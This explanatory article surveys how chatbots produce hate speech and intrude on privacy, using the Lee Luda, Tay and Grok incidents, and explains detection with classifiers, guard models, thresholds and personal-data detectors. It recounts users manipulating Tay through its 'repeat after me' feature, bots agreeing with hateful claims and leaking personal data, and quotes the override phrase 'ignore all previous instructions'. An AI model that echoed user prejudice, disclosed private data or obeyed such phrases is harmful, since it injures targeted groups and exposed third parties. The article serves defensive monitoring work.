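# Hate Speech and Privacy Intrusion by Public Chatbots: Detection, Warning Rates and Design Responses

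## What counts as hate speech or privacy intrusion by a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Public chatbots include general assistants such as ChatGPT, companion bots with the persona of a friend or partner, customer-service bots, and bots that outside developers run on messaging apps and voice platforms. Any of them can produce or endorse hateful language, and can also ask for, infer or disclose personal information that it has no good reason to handle. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda did both within weeks of its launch.

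Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. More than 750,000 people used it in less than a month. Complaints about its remarks on minorities soon followed. The South China Morning Post reported conversations in which the bot wrote that it "despised" gay people and would "rather die" than live with a disability. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021 and apologised for the discriminatory remarks. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, preserves the company's statement.

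Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that the chatbot Lee Luda's replies also revealed the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who used a different Scatter Lab product, a dating-advice app. Customers of that app submitted excerpts of their chats on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service, to get advice. Scatter Lab told them it would use their data but gave them no choice, and it never asked the other person in each chat for permission.

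South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021 and ruled on 28 April. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English account of the decision, Scatter Lab had trained Lee Luda's model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The bot chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so each reply was something a real woman had sent to somebody she knew. This design probably explains much of both failures, since the bot could repeat a prejudiced remark or a home address from the database word for word.

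The commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, and the central one concerned consent. People who logged in to Scatter Lab's apps accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission held that nobody could have foreseen from this phrase that their private messages would go into a chatbot. The company had also posted AI models and 1,431 messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The messages revealed 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's sex and relationships. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists further violations: Scatter Lab processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, collected data from children under 14 without asking a guardian, and kept the records of people who had closed their accounts.

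The sanction came to 103.3 million won (then about US$92,900), which Jo divides into a fine of 55.5 million and a penalty of 47.8 million. That is roughly 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. In June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded plaintiffs in a civil suit far more for the same conduct, up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*, a law firm's case summary. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the bot counted as scientific research. Scatter Lab has appealed.

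All the violations that Jo lists concern what the company did with data, not particular replies, although the replies exposed the violations. The company apologized for the hateful remarks but received no penalty for them from the commission, which was applying a data protection law. The decision is a good guide to what a company may not do with private messages, but it doesn't establish how often Lee Luda insulted a minority or recited somebody's address.

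### Hate speech, harassment and toxicity

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Harassment is abusive or threatening language aimed at a person for any reason. Some screening tools instead measure toxicity, which concerns a remark's effect on a discussion. Perspective API is a free Google service that scores comments, and its guide, *How it Works*, defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave the discussion.

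Mild examples show how hate speech, harassment and toxicity differ. "People of that faith should not be allowed to teach" is hate speech because it demeans people for their religion. It singles out no individual, and it contains no rude words, so a tool that looks for rudeness could easily miss it. "Nobody here likes you, and your questions are stupid" is toxic and is harassment, but it is not hate speech because it does not involve a protected characteristic. "Only an idiot would put the milk in first", said in a discussion of tea, might well score as toxic, but few people would call it hate speech or harassment.

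Companies also define hate speech differently. OpenAI's moderation service, which lets developers screen text, treats a message as hate if it targets people for their religion, caste, nationality, race or ethnicity, or for their gender, sexuality or disability. Hateful content about any other group (OpenAI's example is chess players) counts as harassment, even if it is aimed at no one in particular. Age is not on OpenAI's list, so a remark that demeans old people would count as harassment there but as hate speech under a policy that protects age. Threats of violence have their own subcategories. Perspective gives separate scores for insult, profanity, threat and "identity attack". Identity attack is probably the closest of these to hate speech.

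A toxicity rate for one bot therefore can't be compared with a hate rate for another, and no formula converts one into the other. Comparing them would require labeling the messages again. Google will also switch Perspective off after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to rerun its old toxicity measurements with the same tool after that date.

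"Offensive content" covers hate speech, harassment and other abusive language where the distinctions between them do not matter. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) use the term in much this way in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, their survey of what can go wrong with chatbots built for open-ended conversation. They stress that offence is partly subjective and that a classification should respect the norms of the community concerned. Whether content is offensive also depends on who hears it. In one of their examples, a social bot read out a newspaper article that said Santa Claus was dead, which is harmless to an adult but may not be to a five-year-old.

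### Starting offensive talk and agreeing with it

Dinan and colleagues named two effects, based on whether the system or the user introduces offensive content. In the instigator effect, the system generates the harmful content itself. In the yea-sayer effect, the user supplies it, and the system agrees or gives some other unsatisfactory answer. They link the second effect to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which used pattern matching to reflect users' own phrases back to them and could not interpret their meaning.

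In one example of yea-saying, a tester told Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate the problems they have at work, and Zo answered "Heck women:(". An even plainer case is the reply "I agree with you!", which is objectionable only because it answers a hateful statement. Since yea-saying depends on both messages, anyone who checks each assistant turn (one reply by the chatbot, the usual unit for counting failures) without the message it answers will miss many cases.

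Dinan and colleagues also think that the two effects need different remedies. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a simple model on data filtered by a partly automatic method. The model produced less offensive language of its own but still responded inappropriately to abusive users. Dinan and colleagues conclude that better data and modelling choices could stop a bot from instigating, but that fixing a yea-sayer requires the bot to understand what the user has just said. The paper dates from 2021, when models were much worse at following a conversation than they are now. Lack of understanding may therefore no longer be the main cause of yea-saying, but the distinction between the two effects does not depend on the cause.

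The line between a user's hate speech and a bot's commonly blurs when the bot writes what the user requested, such as a joke that demeans some nationality. The user supplied the idea, but the bot wrote the words. Dinan and colleagues discuss replies that users deliberately provoke under the "instigator" heading, with Tay and Lee Luda as examples, so they classify content by who produced it rather than who wanted it. An "instigator" count based on their definition will therefore include many replies that the bot would never have produced unprompted.

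Tay, the bot the instigator effect is named after, is a case of this kind. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs what happened. Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and its similar bot in China, Xiaoice, had held 40 million conversations without major trouble. But Tay had a "repeat after me" feature and learned from what it repeated. Users who noticed this fed it racist and abusive lines. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. A week later, while testing repairs, the team accidentally put it back online, and it repeatedly posted the same sentence to more than 200,000 people's feeds.

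The episode made live monitoring a concern because testing before release had not been enough. The public caused the failure by behaving in ways the testers had not anticipated. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 100 a minute, far more than the Microsoft employees editing tweets by hand could read. Rivas and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any filter on what Tay learned. They also speculate that the bot might have done better on a platform with stricter moderation than Twitter. Lee Luda is some evidence against this, since that bot talked to people in a messaging app and got its prejudices from private chats. Still, the problem recurred on Twitter, now called X, in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks there.

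### Three forms of privacy intrusion

Privacy intrusion means that a chatbot asks for personal information it does not need, or finds, infers or reveals information about someone without justification. The definition includes need and justification because many bots handle personal data properly. A bank's bot, for example, must ask which account a customer means, but a bot that recommends films has no reason to ask. Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024), in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, refer to Helen Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity, which holds that the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. Intrusion is most serious when it involves sensitive personal information, such as health details, identity numbers, account credentials or a home address.

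The simplest form of privacy intrusion is an unnecessary question, such as when a shoe shop's chatbot requires a date of birth before giving a parcel's location. Gumusel and colleagues apply legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of sixteen privacy harms to chatbots, and the taxonomy classes this kind of questioning as "interrogation". They point out that power plays a part, since users may feel obliged to answer in order to continue.

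A bot can also find, infer or reveal data about a third person. For example, a user might paste a stranger's public posts into an assistant and ask where she lives, and the assistant might work out her street from the view from a window, a bus route and the name of a café. In Solove's taxonomy, gathering scattered information about a person is called aggregation and linking it to them is called identification, and both can cause harm before anyone publishes anything. The stranger is not part of the conversation and will probably never hear of it, so an operator (the business or developer that runs the bot) that relies on user complaints is unlikely to find out.

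Finally, a bot can repeat data from its training material or from other users' chats, as Lee Luda did with the bank account numbers. Such leaks often involve what Solove calls secondary use, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Opinions differ on how broadly to define the original purpose. Gumusel and colleagues treat training to improve future conversations as the proper primary purpose of the data a chatbot collects, and give the sale of users' data as an example of secondary use. Scatter Lab fails even that fairly generous test, because the messages it used came from a dating-advice service, not from earlier conversations with the bot.

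Leaks of this last kind usually expose a third person too, so the categories overlap in whom they harm but differ in where the information came from. An assistant that searches the web for a stranger's address and one that reproduces it from training data may output the same text, but the operator would have to fix different parts of the system.

A user who volunteers information is in a different position from these people. If someone writes "I have diabetes, can I eat this?", a bot that uses that health detail in its answer does not intrude on anyone's privacy. It would intrude if it went on to ask for the user's full name and clinic, or if the diabetes turned up in another person's chat. A monitor that counted all conversations containing personal data would include every such question about diet. The distinction is not always clear, since Gumusel and colleagues review research in which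 a chatbot's manner affected how much people were willing to disclose, and it is debatable how voluntary a disclosure is when the bot's design encouraged it.

There is less evidence on privacy intrusion than on hate speech. Gumusel and colleagues interviewed 13 people who used two chatbots, which is enough to show what kinds of harm people experience or fear but not how common these are. Dinan and colleagues placed leaks of personal information outside the scope of their survey. Privacy intrusion is also harder to recognise. Readers can generally judge a slur from the reply and the message before it, but they cannot tell from the text alone whether an address is real, is a matter of public record, or belongs to the user who asked for it.

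### Terms for counting failures

Operators mostly use software for the first review of messages. A classifier is a model that gives a message a score for a category such as hate. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a score for each category along with a yes-or-no flag, and OpenAI now offers developers scores for the user's message and the model's reply together. The flagging threshold is the score above which a message is flagged. A grader is a language model instructed to judge whether a reply breaks a written policy, so an operator can change its criteria by rewriting the policy.

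Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true violations, and recall is the share of true violations that are flagged. Prevalence is the share of ordinary traffic that contains a violation, and published figures are easiest to compare per 100,000 assistant turns. Suppose a bot sends 100,000 replies, 50 of them hateful, and a classifier flags 80, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/80, or 50%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. The prevalence is 50 per 100,000, but an operator who only counted flags would report 80. Raising the classifier's threshold would normally remove some of the 40 false alarms but increase the number of missed hateful replies above the current 10.

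## How offensive content is detected in a conversation

An operator can check for offensive content at four points: when the user's message arrives, while the model is composing a reply, once the reply is complete, and later in the stored logs. If a user writes to a shopping assistant, "The new family next door are immigrants, so they'll steal my parcels, won't they?" and it answers "Yes, probably", it is agreeing with an offensive claim. This is called yea-saying, and some of these checks cannot detect it.

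### From the user's message to the logs

The input check examines the user's message and any earlier turns, without seeing the bot's reply. It can stop an exchange early, but if a user says that people born in a certain place are thieves, it can't tell whether the bot would have agreed or objected. An operator that blocks on this check alone will lose some good replies. The model card for Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, gives some evidence of this. According to the copy on NVIDIA's site, filtering inputs reduced violations more than filtering outputs did in some internal tests, but it also raised refusals more. The check also makes the user wait longer, unless the operator runs it while the model is writing.

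The chatbot's model works from the whole conversation and the operator's instructions, and its developer has usually trained it to decline or correct hateful suggestions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies directly and use their reasoning to apply them. This adds no delay beyond the reasoning itself, but it is of little use for monitoring, because any bad reply that gets through is one the model has judged acceptable, and the operator has no separate score to track.

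The output check can use the reply together with the message it answers, which is necessary to catch yea-saying. Many chatbots show a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, but OpenAI's moderation service returns scores only once the reply is complete. An operator must therefore either delay the reply until the check finishes or show it immediately and remove it later if necessary. OpenAI's guide warns that the moderation step can fail and return an error instead of scores. Software that treated a missing score as a clean one would let the reply through unchecked.

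In a 2020 experiment that Dinan and colleagues review, researchers ran a classifier on both the user's messages and the bot's, and substituted a stock reply when it flagged either as offensive. This worked better than cleaning the training data or blocking listed words.

Reviewing logs does not delay the chatbot's replies. Reviewers have the entire conversation, including whatever the user said after the reply, and have time to use slow graders and human readers. However, they can only limit the damage, because the user has already seen the reply. OpenAI describes an intermediate approach in which a slow grader sometimes runs alongside the conversation, so that the reply goes out promptly and the system can still intervene. Small classifiers tuned for high recall first select the messages worth grading. OpenAI gives biology and self-harm as examples of this sequence, but not hate. Even with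 these measures, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches.

### Word lists

A word list is the simplest detector. It checks whether a text contains any listed word or pattern, with almost no delay. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, tested one on 1.5 million English user messages from 2023, mostly from people trying out and comparing chatbots. Their list had eight categories of hostility or pressure towards the assistant, each with 7 to 16 patterns. A language model then checked a sample of the matches, counting quotations, fiction and translation requests as false alarms.

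Precision was 82% for attempts to override the bot's instructions, 30% for insults, 11.5% for profanity and close to zero for the list's hate category. This is roughly what one would expect, since people who try to override a bot tend to reuse stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", while a swear word can occur in almost any sentence.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the list's matches with an OpenAI moderation model's labels for the same messages. Of the messages the list matched, the model labelled only 10% as harassment or hate. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.12. Much of this gap arises because the list was meant to catch hostility towards the assistant, whereas the moderation model also flagged requests for racist jokes and stories. An operator that replaced one with the other would see its numbers change a great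 deal even if its users behaved the same way.

### Trained toxicity classifiers

Developers train a classifier on many texts that people have labelled. The classifier then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Perspective API is the best-known example. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. The API was free, covered 18 languages and answered in about 100 milliseconds.

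Perspective's design is poorly suited to chatbots. It scores each text in isolation, so "Yes, probably" gets the same score whatever the question was. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit its documentation doesn't mention, so abuse later in a long reply doesn't affect the score. Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs the service, normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such comments in real traffic are toxic.

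Perspective API is still running as of early December 2026, but according to its notice, it stopped taking requests from new users in February and will not help existing users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will at least be able to compare its successors with it.

Researchers often report a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score was at most 0.33 at any threshold. That study measured political incivility, which isn't quite what Perspective was built to detect, but researchers have often used the tool for such related purposes.

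Newer classifiers of this kind have a similar weakness. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) trained a small language model, DistilBERT, separately on three collections of labelled texts. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for the rest, was 0.80 to 0.82 on new texts from the collection it had been trained on. But after training on social media comments, it scored only 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe hate detectors. Labelling every HateCheck text as hateful would have scored 0.41. A classifier's result on its own test set is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on a chatbot's conversations.

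### Moderation services and guard models

A moderation service is a trained classifier that a company runs for others. OpenAI's service is free but does not accept audio, so a voice bot's operator must transcribe speech first.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds (1 is perfect). The model scored 0.79 for hate, 0.83 for harassment and 0.71 for threatening hate. The document dates from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024 on public data, so the scores are weak evidence about conversations with today's chatbots. They also don't show the error rate at the threshold a particular operator uses.

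A guard model is a language model adapted for classification, and most guard models work from a written policy. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the operator of Llama Guard 4 supplies a list of prohibited categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. The operator must omit the bot's answer when checking a user's message, but include the user's message as context when checking the bot's answer. Operators can rewrite the category descriptions.

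According to the model card on NVIDIA's site, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of harmful English replies (its recall) and 11% of safe ones (its false positive rate). Both figures are averages over 13 kinds of harm, so the results for hate alone may be better or worse. Meta's documentation still presents Llama Guard 4 as the latest version. But Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models and is unrelated to the chatbot Grok, dropped it on 5 March 2026. Groq recommended gpt-oss-safeguard-20b instead, according to its *Model Deprecation* page.

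OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview, in two sizes that anyone can download. The model takes a policy and a message or a whole chat, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both sizes on OpenAI's own 2022 moderation dataset, and between 79% and 80% on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. When OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them, accuracy was 46% for the larger model and 44% for the smaller. The smaller model therefore seems the sensible choice for most operators. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than either.

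Guard models differ in what they flag. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters and guard models, compared three guard models on the same sentences. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60. The outlier was Llama Guard, whose categories give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as unsafe.

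### General language models as graders

An operator can also use a general-purpose model as the grader. In October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues compared two such commercial models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with several "structured decision models", which are usually smaller and choose from a fixed list of answers. The table shows macro-F1 for the two commercial models and two of the decision models, Jev and Laya. The delay and price figures are for HateCheck.

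| Model | HateCheck test cases | Texts written to fool classifiers | Posts from Twitter and Gab | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | Median delay | Price per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1,426 ms | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 844 ms | $0.12 |
| Jev | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 336 ms | $0.03 |
| Laya | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 48 ms | run locally |

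The best graders make few mistakes on HateCheck, but their advantage shrinks on real posts and disappears on the mixed comments, where Laya did as well as Sol in about a thirtieth of the time. Another small model, Decider, scored highest on those comments, at 0.80. Users would notice a 1.4-second delay if they had to wait for the grader, but it doesn't matter when the grader works on logs.

Evidence is mixed on whether graders and guard models follow a rewritten policy. Paschalides and colleagues gave the decision models and one guard model each collection's own definition of hate speech, and compared the results with those from a question without the definition. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a decision model's verdicts, but agreement with the human labels clearly improved in only 8 of 28 comparisons and clearly worsened in another 8. An operator that rewrites its policy should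 therefore test the new wording on labelled examples before relying on it.

### Choosing a flagging threshold

To choose a flagging threshold, an operator usually has people label a sample of replies, then counts the errors at several thresholds. This table illustrates the procedure with invented scores for eight replies, which are far too few for real use.

| Reply | Score | Hateful? | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
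|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a nationality vermin | 0.96 | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Says people of one faith should not teach | 0.83 | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Quotes a slur to explain its history | 0.74 | No | – | Flag | Flag |
| Agrees that immigrants steal | 0.58 | Yes | – | Flag | Flag |
| Lists support groups for gay Muslims | 0.41 | No | – | – | Flag |
| Condemns a racist chant and repeats it | 0.33 | No | – | – | Flag |
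| Uses a coded phrase for an ethnic group | 0.22 | Yes | – | – | Flag |
| Gives a weather forecast | 0.02 | No | – | – | – |

At a threshold of 0.8, the detector wrongly flags no replies but misses two hateful ones. At 0.5, it misses one and wrongly flags one. At 0.2, it misses none but wrongly flags three, including the support groups.

The best threshold depends on how bad a missed hateful reply is compared with a wrong flag. If a wrong flag counts as 1 and a miss as *w*, the errors add up to 2*w* at 0.8, *w* + 1 at 0.5, and 3 at 0.2. The highest threshold is best if *w* is below 1, the middle one if it is between 1 and 2, and the lowest if it is above 2. An operator that deletes flagged replies automatically may set *w* fairly low, since each wrong flag removes a legitimate answer. One that only sends them to a reviewer can set it much higher. An operator can also use two thresholds, blocking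 replies above the higher one and reviewing those between the two.

The same trade-off appears in real results. Paschalides and colleagues tested Luna and Sol on 1,924 posts from Twitter and Gab, 594 of them hateful. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts with a precision of 49%, while Sol caught 78% with a precision of 64%. Luna therefore missed about 36 hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 580 others, while Sol missed about 130 and wrongly flagged about 260.

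In some settings, no threshold is good enough. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of tweets in several languages, found that precision stayed low even among the highest-scoring tweets, and that lowering the threshold mostly added false positives. Precision was low partly because hate is rare in ordinary traffic. An operator should therefore tune its threshold on a sample of its own traffic, not on a collection rich in hate.

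A threshold can also go out of date. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without a public log of changes. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, and warns that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration. An operator could guard against this by rescoring the same few hundred labelled replies every month.

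### Where detectors go wrong

Many false alarms come from text that mentions hate without expressing it. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", and flagged too much counter-speech, which is speech that answers or condemns hate. This matters for chatbots because a good reply to a hateful message is counter-speech. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The best graders have probably reduced the problem, since Sol makes few errors on HateCheck, which includes counter-speech and negated hate, but many operators will use a cheaper grader.

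Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested moderation systems and general models on 300 social media posts containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems' agreement with the community's majority was close to chance, with kappas from -0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, where the highest kappa was 0.04. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

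These results probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The labellers were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which a detector cannot determine from the post alone, and WildGuard was designed for requests to chatbots, not for tweets. Still, instructing a model to allow reclaimed language did not fully solve the problem. When Chance and Chang gave this instruction to ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model had not become better at telling the two apart. The effect was much like raising the threshold. For a chatbot, most of these errors will fall on users' messages, since a bot belongs to no group that could reclaim a slur. An operator that blocks inputs on such a score could end up refusing to talk to Black or gay users who write as they normally do.

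Dialect causes related errors. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, as some academic classifiers do. They could not trace the cause because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or what instructions the labellers followed. They give no error rate for dialect, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unclear.

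Detectors make the opposite error with coded language, which attacks a group through allusions or stock phrases that contain no slur. All five services in *Lost in Moderation* missed too much of it, especially when the targets were LGBTQIA+ people. In the table of graders above, Laya caught only 55% of the hateful texts written to fool classifiers, which gives a rough idea of how much a fast detector can miss when people try to evade it. Sol did much better on the same texts, so sending uncertain cases from a fast detector to a strong grader should help. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with Laya and Sol, and macro-F1 improved on all three collections.

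Performance also falls outside English. Llama Guard 4 detects 69% of unsafe replies in English but only 43% on average across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Its false positive rate also drops, from 11% to 3%, which suggests that it flags fewer replies overall. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed replies, if the operator has access to the underlying scores. Perspective scored one insult 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi. But it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An operator therefore needs a labelled sample, and perhaps a separate threshold, for each language it serves.

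Finally, hate can emerge over several turns. A user might establish that "the visitors" will stand for some ethnic group and then, ten messages later, ask what should be done about the visitors. A reply that recommends driving them out is hateful only in light of the earlier message, so a detector that scores single messages will miss it. Llama Guard judges only the last message, but it receives the conversation and could in principle make the connection. gpt-oss-safeguard can classify a full chat. There seems to be no published error rate for either on hate of this kind. The tests described above mostly use single posts or sentences, so detectors may perform worse on long conversations than those results suggest.

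### Disagreement among human labellers

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, and people disagree about what is hateful. A common solution is to use the majority label and discard posts without one. Paschalides and colleagues did this for both collections of real social media posts in their study. The discarded posts are likely to be the hardest to classify, so the published scores are for an easier task than running a live system, which has to classify every reply.

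Majority labels can also be wrong. If three people label each post, and each independently applies the policy correctly 85% of the time, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. A perfect detector would then appear to make errors on about 6% of posts, and a difference of two or three points between detectors would mean little. In practice, labellers' errors are not independent, because people with similar backgrounds tend to read a remark similarly. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite research showing that labellers' demographics and beliefs affect what they call toxic in borderline cases. Adding more labellers from the same background would not correct the errors they share.

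The effect appeared when Paschalides and colleagues tested how well models separate hateful, offensive and normal posts. Sol classified 42% of the offensive posts as hateful. A simple statistical classifier based on word and letter frequencies scored slightly higher than Sol overall (0.64 against 0.60), even though it captures far less of a post's meaning. The classifier had trained on labels from the same collection, so it had probably learned where those labellers drew the line between hateful and offensive, which Sol could not have got from a general definition.

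Raw agreement between raters can also overstate how reliable their labels are. Zeng and colleagues checked their language-model judge by having one of their team label some of the same messages without seeing its verdicts. On profanity, the two agreed 91% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.62. Both rejected most of the matches, so they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. An operator that reports "91% agreement with human reviewers" should also report kappa, who the reviewers were and how it handled disagreements.

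## How personal information, and requests for it, are detected

Monitoring privacy involves detecting three separate things: personal data in a text, questions from the bot that ask for such data, and users' requests for data about somebody else. Suppose a delivery bot asks a customer for a postcode and then for a national identity number. The second question is probably an intrusion, but it contains no personal data, so a detector that looks for personal data will find nothing until the customer answers.

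### Patterns and check digits

The oldest way to find personal data is to search for strings with a fixed form. Email addresses are easy to find because few other strings look like them. Bank card numbers are harder, since 16 digits could also be an order number or tracking code. Software can rule out many of these other numbers with the Luhn check, which tests whether the last digit matches the one a card issuer would calculate from the rest.

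The check doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the dummy number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. In 1234 5678 9012 3456, the doubled digits become 2, 6, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 and 1, which add up to 32. The remaining digits also add up to 32, so the total is 64 and the number fails.

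For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit passes the check, so about 10% of random 16-digit strings pass. The check also does not show what a number is for. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, say a detector should ignore 4111 1111 1111 1111 if it is an order number. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.) They also want the detector to flag 1234-5678-9012-3456 if the user calls it a credit card number, even though it fails the check. This seems sensible, since the user may have mistyped one digit of a real card number.

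### Named-entity recognition

Names and places have no fixed form, so developers train a model on labelled text to mark the words that refer to a person, place, organisation or date. This is called named-entity recognition. Presidio, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft, combines this method with pattern matching and nearby context words, and researchers often use Presidio as a baseline.

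Presidio often flags text that looks like personal information but is not. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), its precision for dates of birth was only 51% because it flagged dates of every kind, and it did not cover postcodes or street addresses. Mathematics tutoring is even harder because the text is full of harmless numbers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only about a quarter of Presidio's flags were correct, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus reached 93% precision with a prompt adapted to mathematics.

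### Language-model detectors

Language models can use more of the context. Some detectors, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, are small models retrained to label each word. Privacy Filter has eight categories, including private addresses, account numbers and passwords. An operator can also instruct a general-purpose model to list the personal data in a text. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic texts in 25 languages. Its "high sensitivity" group includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

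| Detector | Method | F1 | Recall for high-sensitivity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and named-entity recognition | 0.20 | 7% |
| GLiNER | Entity recognition with categories chosen by the operator | 0.32 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small model that labels each word | 0.51 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | General model with an instruction | 0.60 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model with an instruction | 0.64 | 77% |

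Presidio's 7% probably reflects its coverage as much as its accuracy, because the test included 51 types of data and Presidio detected almost no instances of many of them. The sensitivity groups are also somewhat uncertain, since agreement was low (kappa = 0.25) when people checked which group an item belonged in.

Pattern matching still works well for identifiers with a fixed format. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio found every US social security number. A language model had the best overall F1 score, but on unfamiliar data it found only 78% of people's names, while spaCy, an ordinary entity recogniser, found 95%. However, *PIIBench* (2026) reports that Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers in the test, although Presidio has a recogniser for them. One possible reason is that the numbers were invented and failed the Luhn check.

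Published F1 scores for OpenAI Privacy Filter, a detector of personal information, vary widely. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) reports 0.96 on a large public collection. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 0.59 on 100 examples that came with the model, with dates making up 44.5% of the false alarms.

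Some of this variation comes from differences in labelling, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the labelling rules. Hsu and Berlin's own detector found 92% of the social security numbers in one collection when scored against their labels, but only 24% when the same output was scored against the original labels. The original labels often marked strings that nothing in the sentence identified, such as "YV9022888", which was labelled a passport number in a sentence that only reminded someone to bring it.

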